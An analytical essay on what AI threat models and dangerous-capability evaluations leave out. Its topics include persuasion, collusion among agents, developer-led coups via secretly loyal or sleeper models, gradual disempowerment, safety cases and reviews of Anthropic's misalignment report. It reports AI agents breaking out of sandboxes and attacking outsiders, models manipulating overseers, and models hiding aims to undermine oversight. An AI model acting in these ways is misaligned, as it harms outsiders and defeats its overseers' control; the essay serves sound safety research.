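For a company that secretly tilts its chatbot, the covert campaign is the better guide, and it is fairly reassuring, though it doesn't rule out harm. In a referendum with ten million voters, half of whom use the chatbot, a 1-point shift among users would change 50,000 votes. Each changed vote moves from one side to the other, so the margin would move by 100,000 votes, or 1 per cent of the total, and some referendums are decided by less than that.

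The open-conversation experiment may be the better guide to a model that tries to persuade its overseers. Staff who supervise an AI agent read its writing all day as part of their job, so the lack of exposure that weakened the covert campaign wouldn't protect them. They also get the kind of long, dense, fast messages that gave the AI its advantage over the debaters. But they have better reasons for suspicion than a survey volunteer, and they can check an agent's claims against its actions. None of these experiments shows which set of factors matters more.

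Companion chatbots also have plenty of exposure to their users, but there is little evidence about how persuasive they are. In the covert campaign, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, as we would expect if companionship made people easier to persuade. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study tested twelve weeks with a research assistant, which is very different from confiding in a companion for a year.

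### Should the category have stayed?

OpenAI's decision looks better after the November experiment than it did at the time. A false belief spread among a million people kills no one unless people act on it, and there is usually time to argue back. Google DeepMind accepts much of this, citing the slower pace of harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to require the most expensive security for manipulative models. If exposure matters as much as Velez and colleagues found, a test before release will miss much of what determines the risk, and monitoring how people use the model afterwards may well be more informative.

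A threshold based on persuasiveness alone would also restrict useful models. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Under OpenAI's old definition, that result would have counted towards a dangerous rating. OpenAI would also have had to decide whether a model that beats championship debaters matches a "country-wide change agent", whose influence presumably depends a good deal on fame and an audience.

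But the reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 mostly concern one threat model, in which its customers use its products for political influence. Rules for customers don't stop a company from altering its own chatbot. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI removed the category, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The insertions were crude enough for users to notice at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch subtler attempts by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers, which requires neither a persuasion test nor the company's cooperation.

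Usage rules don't bind a model that misleads its overseers, and a company can't monitor a stolen copy. Slow harm also isn't always reversible. If a covert campaign swung an election, investigators might prove it only after the winner had spent a year in office.

The case for removing the general persuasion category is therefore reasonable for mass political influence but much weaker for manipulation of overseers or people who control important systems. In those cases, persuasion is one step towards a harm that OpenAI already tracks, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI could have dropped the category and still required a persuasion test wherever an attack depends on persuading someone. Its research categories partly address these cases, but none has a persuasion threshold.

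## Which routes to harm the tests leave out

OpenAI dropped persuasion deliberately and gave its reasons. Other pathways to harm are missing from the tests because many threat models share certain assumptions, whether or not anyone chose them:

1. The harm happens in a single event.
2. One AI model acts alone.
3. The attacker is an outsider or the AI itself, rather than the developer or a government.
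4. The danger begins when the public gets access to the model.
5. The harm comes from what a model does, rather than from how society comes to depend on it.

A novice who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon fits all five assumptions, which may help explain why biological weapons appear on every list compared earlier. Evaluators could miss a danger that breaks one of these assumptions, no matter how well they run each test.

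### Many small harms

The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an alternative called the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions could include disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, which people usually discuss separately from existential risk.

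The risk formula given earlier adds up the pathways as if each did the same damage regardless of the others, so it doesn't describe this well. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. AI-related frauds, hoaxes and outages use up 60 units of that capacity each year, and repairs restore 40. After three years the capacity is down to 40, and the country collapses in a banking crisis of 50 units that it would have survived a year earlier. An evaluator who tested one model for its help with fraud might have correctly reported a harm of one unit.

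If repairs had restored 60 units a year, the same frauds and hoaxes would have done no lasting damage. The danger therefore depends on how fast a society recovers, which no test of a model measures. An evaluation would have to track the society itself, perhaps as regulators check whether banks could survive a recession. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the work of managing this kind of risk downstream of the model, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

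Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical thresholds using historical precedents and regular monitoring, but she leaves that to other work. The hypothesis is hard to test without thresholds, because almost any bad trend could count as erosion, and the fact that a society hasn't collapsed yet is no evidence against the hypothesis.

### Several models at once

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and points out that other surveys of AI risk mostly consider individual systems. One of its case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market.

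Suppose two petrol stations on the same road buy the same pricing program, which matches any price cut by a rival but never cuts first. An inspector tests the program against a human competitor, sees it match every cut, and approves it. Once both stations use it, neither ever cuts its price, and drivers keep paying too much. The inspector measured the program correctly, but the collusion arises only when two copies compete with each other, which the inspector didn't test.

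Evaluators could run agents together and watch what they do. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, is a method for auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion. But twenty models make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios, and each group might behave differently on each task, so evaluators would need a threat model to decide which groups and tasks to test.

Some of the best evidence about cooperation between agents came from ExploitGym, a test that wasn't meant to measure it, when OpenAI's agents shared their message board. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) adds a little evidence on whether models would help an agent that approached them openly. It sent 24 models written requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. When the requester claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help it take power from someone else roughly doubled.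 This is mildly reassuring, but answering one message from a self-declared agent is very different from working with one for weeks.

### When the developer is the threat

Evaluators who test for misuse usually assume an attacker has to get round the developer's safeguards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who might not have to, such as the head of an AI company, a head of state or a senior military officer.

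Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can disobey orders or tell the press about them. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent. A head of state could staff an army with systems that obey only him. A company's chief executive could have models built with a secret loyalty that would pass their security tests and later betray their users. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

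A capability test would reveal some of the skills involved, but not whom the model serves or who can use it. For secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing the model, its training data and the code used to train it. They admit that this could be very hard, since researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. A model that openly obeys one person has no hidden loyalty to find, so evaluators would have to check whether it refuses an unlawful order from its rightful commander. Exclusive access depends on who can use the model, not on the model itself, so an auditor would learn more about it from the company's access records.

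PowerBench includes a rough version of the refusal test. On average, models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6 per cent of requests to take it from someone else. For taking power, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Refusals showed no such rise for control requests, which shifted no power but which a model might decline for other reasons, so the models seem to respond to the scale of a power grab. Most requests to take power from a society still got at least some help, but Martorell and colleagues specified no illegal means, and helping with some of these requests may have been proper.

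These results apply to an ordinary user of a model whose training is intact, not to an executive with access to a version trained without refusals.

Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, do take a government as the actor. They built their test from over 2,100 real operations by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad, and found that most of the 17 models they tested would help at least some of the time. But the government is using another organisation's model, so it is still an outsider. Covering a government that commissions its own model, or gives orders to the company that makes one, would take a different test.

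Davidson and colleagues describe AI that surpasses top human experts, which they considered much more advanced than the models of April 2025. Two of their three scenarios also require governments or armies to hand important work to AI. They do not say how many leaders would try to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies, so history gives only weak support for expecting one in the countries where most leading AI companies are based.

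Another problem is who would run the tests, because a chief executive who wanted to seize power could cancel them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose. They think the protections would still help, because the leader would need other people's agreement to remove some of them, and because many leaders might attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity came up.

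### Before the public gets the model

Developers have done more to correct the assumption that danger begins at release. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers models that the company runs only internally, and METR has examined agents inside four companies. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders during testing.

But a test just before public release can come too late. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a chief executive has AI systems build the next generation of models to be secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to the one after it. By the time anyone outside the company tests a model, compromised systems may have written much of the code and chosen much of the training data. Evaluators would need to test each model before the company used it for research, and keep records of who had changed what.

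Anthropic also acknowledges a risk that could arise even if its own models never misbehaved. By building capable models and showing that they make money, the company may help other developers build similar ones sooner, without equally good safeguards. Anthropic isn't sure whether speeding up AI development increases or reduces risk overall, and it treats this as a caveat to its conclusion that the risks from its models are low. Capability tests can't resolve this uncertainty, because the harm would come from another company's model.

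### When every system works as intended

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that harm becomes likely even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed, but some historians think this constraint helped start the First World War.

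Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the categories by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference. Stopping a poisoner prevents a poisoning. But if two nuclear powers each fear that AI will help the other find and destroy its missiles, both have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and putting a calmer general in charge on one side may change little. A test could show that a model is good at finding missiles in satellite images but not whether governments would panic, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the work.

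The same pressures affect how companies use AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though it had detected the victim in time to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but a test of that system would have produced reassuring results and largely missed the cause of the death.

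Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning to the whole of society. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. AI will come to do much of that work better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to make them.
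4. Losses in one area will spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.

Therefore people could permanently lose control of their future, even if every AI system does what its users ask.

Kulveit and colleagues think that even if people noticed the problem and used the state to protect themselves, perhaps by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, this could shift the burden without removing it. A government that taxes its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it instead got its revenue from taxing AI and paid its citizens an allowance, it would have much less to fear from them.

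The third premise seems the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence because they vote. This shows that a group can keep its power after it stops working, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on human workers and soldiers, and that nobody has seen a state that depended on neither. That is true, but it also means we can't learn much from history about whether they are right.

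*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If unemployment or political unrest slowed AI development, their later stages might never happen.

A test of one model could not detect gradual disempowerment, because each model might do its job perfectly while the harm came from millions of people and companies relying on such models. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring society, by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They admit that for many of the systems they want to measure,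 nobody has an outside standard for how well the system serves people, so it would be hard to tell which measurements should cause alarm.

One large study has examined how AI use affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could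 unintentionally make the problem worse.

This kind of monitoring can reveal things that pre-release tests can't, because it observes real people with real problems. But for privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, and they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They also distinguish what they measured from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values in every conversation with Claude, and still lose her job and her political influence to AI.

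### How much do the tests cover?

Coverage is the share of plausible pathways to harm that a set of tests addresses. Nobody has a full list of these pathways, so researchers measure coverage against an official list or a taxonomy instead.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, from those named in the European Union's Code of Practice. They checked these labels against experts' labels for 597 of the questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

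None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research, and none tested for collusion or miscoordination with other AI systems. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while more than 100,000 counted as tests of a model's tendency to make things up.

These numbers make the gap in testing look larger than it is. The six benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge, reasoning and social bias, and weren't designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues recorded in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests, but left those tests out of their sample. They also left out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR. RepliBench, a public benchmark, had been available to test self-replication since April 2025. Prandi and colleagues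 chose benchmarks that companies often cite in public, plus one newer set of questions. The zeros therefore show that a company can't demonstrate compliance using those benchmarks alone, but they don't rule out that someone runs the missing tests.

A coverage figure also depends on a threat model. Prandi and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, because they count false statements and social bias as part of it. Most of the questions about false statements are ordinary exam questions, where a wrong answer counts as making something up. Only 642 questions, about 0.3 per cent of the total, test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone worried that a model could talk an engineer into handing over a password.

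*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven other subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. The researchers scored 186 reports from developers and 248 sources published after release on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, while a developer's report scored 0 on any subject it didn't mention.

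Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown that they could report them. One of the ten people interviewed said that companies avoid the subject because it has become "touchy". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they suggest that companies sometimes leave out a test for reasons other than a judgement about risk.

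Studies of what the tests leave out also omit several of the pathways in this section. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on inequality, employment and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model. Prandi and colleagues included collusion in their list, but not a developer seizing power or a society that slowly stops needing people.

### Is this neglect?

A danger may be missing from a company's list because the company never considered it, ranked it low, or gave it to another team. OpenAI, for instance, handles political persuasion through rules for its customers, and Anthropic has a group that studies AI's effects on jobs. A company may overlook a danger even when others have written about it for years.

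Developers have good reason to leave some routes to harm out of their tests. Shevlane and colleagues set structural risks aside as poorly suited to model tests, and Kulveit and colleagues evidently agree, since most of what they want to measure is in the economy and politics. It would be unfair to criticise a capability test for not measuring how many corporate decisions AI makes.

Assigning a danger to another team is a complete response only if that team's findings can change what the company does, as reaching a capability threshold can. Anthropic's February report describes its research on jobs as a way to track adoption and gather data, which is useful but doesn't commit the company to act. For gradual disempowerment, then, what's missing is agreement on which measurements should trigger a response and who would have to respond, rather than a model test. A single company probably couldn't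 settle this, because its competitors could keep automating the work it declined to automate.

The argument that a longer list would spread staff too thinly is strong against adding ten new categories but weaker where evaluators could change an assumption in a test they already run. For example, an evaluator with a cyber range could put several agents in it and let them communicate, so leaving out collusion and miscoordination is hard to justify on grounds of staff time or method. None of the company lists compared earlier has either as its own category, even though the Code of Practice names both and OpenAI has seen hundreds of its agents join an attack. Anthropic's February report discusses collusion, but only as one way that models might undermine its tests of their alignment.

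Companies could also test for some of the dangers posed by their own leaders. They already red-team their models, and could include requests from a senior executive or a government minister. They could let outside auditors look for secret loyalties and inspect records of who has used models without safeguards. Anthropic mentions the balance of power as a reason to worry about automated research, but measuring the speed of research doesn't show who controls the results. One argument for giving this danger lower priority is that it requires very advanced AI and a leader willing to use it illegally. If the testing were left to developers, they would be investigating themselves, and a government auditor would be little help if the head of state were the one seeking power.

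## How the assumptions could be stated openly

Suppose a developer's safety report contains this sentence: "The model scored 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and we judge the risk to be low." A reader can't tell which attacker the developer has in mind, why troubleshooting matters to that attacker, or what score would have changed the verdict. The developer could replace the sentence with five statements (the details are invented):

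1. The attacker is one person with a biology degree, no laboratory and six months to spend.
2. The pathway is the production and release of a known biological agent.
3. The bottleneck is hands-on laboratory skill, which the developer thinks written advice does little to supply.
4. The assessment leaves out experienced biologists, teams, new kinds of weapon and specialised design tools.
5. The developer would stop calling the risk low if, in a laboratory trial, people like this attacker succeeded at least twice as often with the model as without it.

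This version is much easier to argue with. A reader can see, for instance, that the troubleshooting score has almost no effect on the conclusion. If hands-on skill is the bottleneck, the developer would presumably have reached the same verdict at 30 per cent or 90, and only a result from a trial it hasn't run would change its mind. A biosecurity official might also object to the fourth statement, because a good troubleshooter could help an experienced biologist who is stuck on one step. Both objections apply to the original sentence too, but a reader would have had to guess at the assumptions to make them.

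### Should regulators require it?

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the tests revealed a dangerous model, if the developer supplied no list of assumptions, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions held "with very high probability". A developer that couldn't meet that standard should probably still run the tests, but couldn't use the results to argue that its model was safe.

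The proposal also covers forecasts about future models, which need further assumptions. One is that the gap in time and computing power between the first warning sign and the dangerous capability will be large enough for developers to notice the warning and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify that assumption, or the assumption that evaluators have considered every pathway open to a model acting on its own. Their rule, applied strictly, would therefore stop work on the most advanced models now.

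People who already favour a halt will count this as a strength. Others could accept only the first half of the proposal, since a regulator could require the list and the review and decide separately what should stop a project. A practical reason to keep the two apart is that developers will have a strong incentive to admit few doubts if admitting one can shut down a product.

### Describing the attacker in advance

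*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project from Tsinghua University, proposes a standard description of the attacker that covers six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fill it in before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would stop them from deciding after a worrying result that only weaker attackers matter.

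The Active Site trial gave novices a fully equipped laboratory. Few real attackers would have so little skill and such good facilities, and a reader could see that at once from a completed profile of this kind.

The six attributes don't include intent. Evaluators usually assume the attacker means harm, but the kind of harm matters, because a group that wants to frighten a city could succeed with a weapon that would be a failure for a group that wants mass deaths. The form also suits human attackers better than AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no money and no organisation in the usual sense. An evaluator most needed to know how far they would go to finish a task.

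*FUSE* shows how a test's designers can state their assumptions in a few lines. It assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field, no laboratory, and the same access to the model as any paying customer. It tests three stages of misuse: the model's knowledge, how well it keeps refusing under repeated pressure, and how usable its answers are when it stops refusing. It excludes poisoned training data, attacks on the software around the model, images and other non-text output, long autonomous tasks, cooperation between agents, and anything that happens in the physical world.

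The list makes clear that a good *FUSE* result is not evidence that a model won't behave like OpenAI's agents. It also limits what a bad result can mean, because the attacker has no laboratory and the pathway therefore ends with written instructions. Readers have to judge for themselves how far instructions would get such a person.

The declared attacker still doesn't quite match the test. The prompts draw on expert-selected questions and an automated system for wearing down refusals, so the questioner is more skilled than the attacker is supposed to be. The designers acknowledge this and regard it as a cautious choice. They also found that their automated judge gave higher scores than human experts did, by 23.8 points out of 100 for the second stage and 18.4 for the third, so they use its scores only to rank models.

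Reporting standards apply the same idea to a developer's whole report. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain, among other things, how a test relates to a threat model, what score would cause concern, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same task. A reviewer using such a checklist would probably have asked Anthropic how a group that scored 25 per cent in its planning trial could have improved fivefold. But a reviewer can complete the checklist without judging whether the threat model is sound.

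### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three kinds for AI. A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (an alignment argument).

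*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts by claiming that its model has no capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. To do this, the developer identifies the threat models, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the test conditions, and attaches the results.

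For the water plant discussed earlier, a simplified version might read:

1. The attackers who matter are novices who start in the plant's office network.
2. They can't do serious damage unless they find a way from there to the control system.
3. The test gave the model at least as much time, and tools at least as good, as these attackers would have.
4. The model found a way through in 1 of 40 attempts.
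5. A success rate that low adds an acceptable amount of risk.

Therefore the model is acceptably safe with respect to attacks on water plants.

An expert who worries about attacks through the plant's software supplier can dispute the first line, and one who thinks attackers will try a thousand times can dispute the fifth. If they had seen only a verdict of "low risk", they might have argued at length before realizing that their objections were different.

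An inability argument stops working when the model passes the tests. OpenAI can't plausibly make one about Astra and cyberattacks, for example, so it has to rely on safeguards and on how the model behaves. Those arguments also depend on threat models. A developer that claims its monitoring would catch a break-in has to assume something about where the break-in would start.

### Attaching numbers

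Most safety cases are built from statements that are either true or false, but evaluators are usually more confident in some than in others. In a quantitative risk model, they assign a number to every term of the risk formula given earlier. They must ask specialists for most of these numbers, because few of the modeled attacks have happened.

SaferAI, the non-profit that rated the companies' frameworks, published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in 2025. Experts looked at how well AI systems did on cyber benchmarks, then estimated how much a system at that level would change the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. SaferAI used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the panel's answers and reasons, and revise their own. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the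 overall risk.

The main benefit of stating assumptions as numbers is that disagreements become visible. One developer might call a risk of one in a hundred "low" and another might use the word for one in a million, and giving the numbers would reveal the difference. The main danger is false precision, for example from wrongly assuming that errors are independent. Suppose an attack pathway has five steps, and experts think the chance of success at each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the errors at the five steps are independent, they partly cancel out, and a simulation gives a 90 per cent range of about 1 to 6 per cent for the whole attack. If the experts are instead consistently too optimistic or consistently too pessimistic, the range widens to about 0.3 to 15 per cent.

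Experts who trained in the same field and read the same reports may well make the same mistakes, so the wider range often reflects the uncertainty better. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts, whose errors may be especially alike. Neither range accounts for a pathway that the panel never considered.

### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report consists of eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Most developers rely on some version of this claim without stating it.

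*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, explains where the claim fits. Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk is harm from naturally emerging misalignment through one of the eight pathways on Anthropic's list, such as poisoning the training data of future models or undermining decisions within major governments. Uncovered risk is harm from naturally emerging misalignment through any other pathway. Engineered risk is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI model deliberately introduced. Claim 7 is that uncovered risk is low.

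According to the guide, Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has a strong case that each pathway is either unlikely or likely to be caught. The guide calls this argument unsatisfying. The last part concerns risk from the eight pathways, so it doesn't directly support a claim about risk outside them. The only remaining support is Anthropic's assurance that it looked hard. Anthropic devotes about two pages to Claim 7 and about nine to Claim 1, which says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed.

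thezvi rejects Claim 7 on similar grounds but suggests what could have made the eight pathways better evidence. Machine-learning researchers keep back some of their data as a "held-out" test set, so that they can check whether a system copes with examples it hasn't seen. If Anthropic had built its safeguards without thinking about these eight pathways, and had then found that the safeguards stopped all of them, it would have had some reason to expect success against a ninth. Because Anthropic had the eight in mind all along, its success against them is much weaker evidence about anything else.

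Anthropic could reply that general safeguards, such as monitoring what its agents do, don't depend on the list. That's fair, but they have to work in practice, and Anthropic noticed the break-ins during its own cyber tests only when it went back to look. The OpenAI incident also suggests that the list may be too narrow. thezvi points out that much of the harm there was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process, whereas Anthropic's threat model centres on models that do harm on purpose.

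Still, critics could make these objections only because Anthropic wrote the claim down. Anthropic also acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too, so outsiders who want to challenge its conclusion know to look for evidence against Claim 1.

### What the reviewers could see

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions.

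Reviewers who have only the written argument can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. To judge Claim 7 properly, they would also need to know which pathways Anthropic's staff had considered and rejected, and how the company uses its models.

METR had far more access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because Anthropic had put the threshold in writing, METR could disagree about whether the models had crossed it while agreeing about the risk. That would have been difficult if Anthropic had published only its conclusion that the risk was low.

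METR's separate assessment of the company's research pace was heavily redacted because greater access had given METR more confidential information to protect. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR tried to indicate wherever it relied on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen of its questions, so readers can see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

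Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an external review of these reports. It had not done so by the time the August report came out.

### What the companies' frameworks declare

Risk reports describe particular models, while frontier safety frameworks contain companies' general commitments. SaferAI's December 2025 rating of twelve frameworks gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores.

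All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. SaferAI thinks a company should express this as a probability and a severity, then use a risk model to show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that level. Companies often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This matters for threat models because a company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts can defend nearly any threshold, whatever its experts think about the pathway.

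SaferAI based these scores on what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. It checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. Its criteria came from a risk-management framework that one of its staff helped write. The rating came out before Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports, so Anthropic received no credit for the eight claims.

SaferAI also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and suggests that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons shows why a log would help. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can replace scarce experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the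 new threshold. A reader with both versions can ask whether the models would have met the old threshold.

thezvi expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some way round it. If that is right, publishing a threshold does less to bind a company than to let everyone see when the company moves it.

### Secrecy, error and boilerplate

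The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help attackers. A detailed threat model for a biological weapon would identify the hardest step and how AI might get someone past it. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from disclosure anything that might alert attackers to new pathways. Most of what a reader needs is less sensitive, and an attacker would learn very little from the five statements at the start of this section. A full quantitative model is riskier because it ranks the steps by difficulty, so a developer might show it only to a regulator or a vetted reviewer.

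However, an exemption for dangerous information could easily expand to cover other information. Keeping information from competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's research assessment, may deserve less deference than keeping it from terrorists. Developers could at least state the reason for each redaction.

A declared assumption can also be wrong. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have written that its agents would stay inside their sandboxes and attack only the targets they were given. A reviewer might have asked for evidence, or might have agreed, as many people running such tests at the time would have. People can list only the assumptions they know they are making. The UK AI Security Institute assumed that its agents might not need instructions to leave outsiders alone, but it wrote this down after the incident, in its report.

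Developers could respond to a disclosure rule by listing every assumption and exclusion their lawyers can think of, as companies do with risks in stock-market filings, until readers can't tell which ones matter. The fifth statement in the rewritten example would be the hardest to hide in such a list, because it requires the developer to name a particular result that would change its mind, and other people can then look for that result.

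## How threat models themselves can be tested

A developer that has stated what result would change its mind about a threat model still needs evidence to check for that result. The most direct evidence would be a record of catastrophes, but no such record exists for most of the harms in question.

Such a record could take centuries to build. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities. Suppose someone thinks these two figures are equally likely to be the true yearly risk. After one year without an epidemic, she should be 50.3 per cent confident in the lower figure, and she would need about 243 such years to become 95 per cent confident. An epidemic in that first year would instead make her 83 per cent confident in the higher figure.

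Smaller incidents happen more often, but people mostly record the kinds they already watch for. Evaluators can still test a threat model indirectly in several ways, though each misses different flaws.

### Changing the attacker or the bottleneck

In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators change one assumption, keep the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. As an invented example, suppose a developer adds safeguards if its model would lead to more than 0.05 extra successful biological attacks per decade.

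| Assumed attacker | Attempts per decade | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.015 |
| Trained biologist | 5 | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| State-backed team | 1 | 30% | 31% | 0.01 |

Although the model quadruples the novice's chances, a developer that considered only novices would release it without safeguards, while one that considered the trained biologist would add them. The developer should therefore learn more about such biologists before paying for another trial with novices. If the total for all three attackers had been below 0.05, the developer could have left open the question of which attackers to consider.

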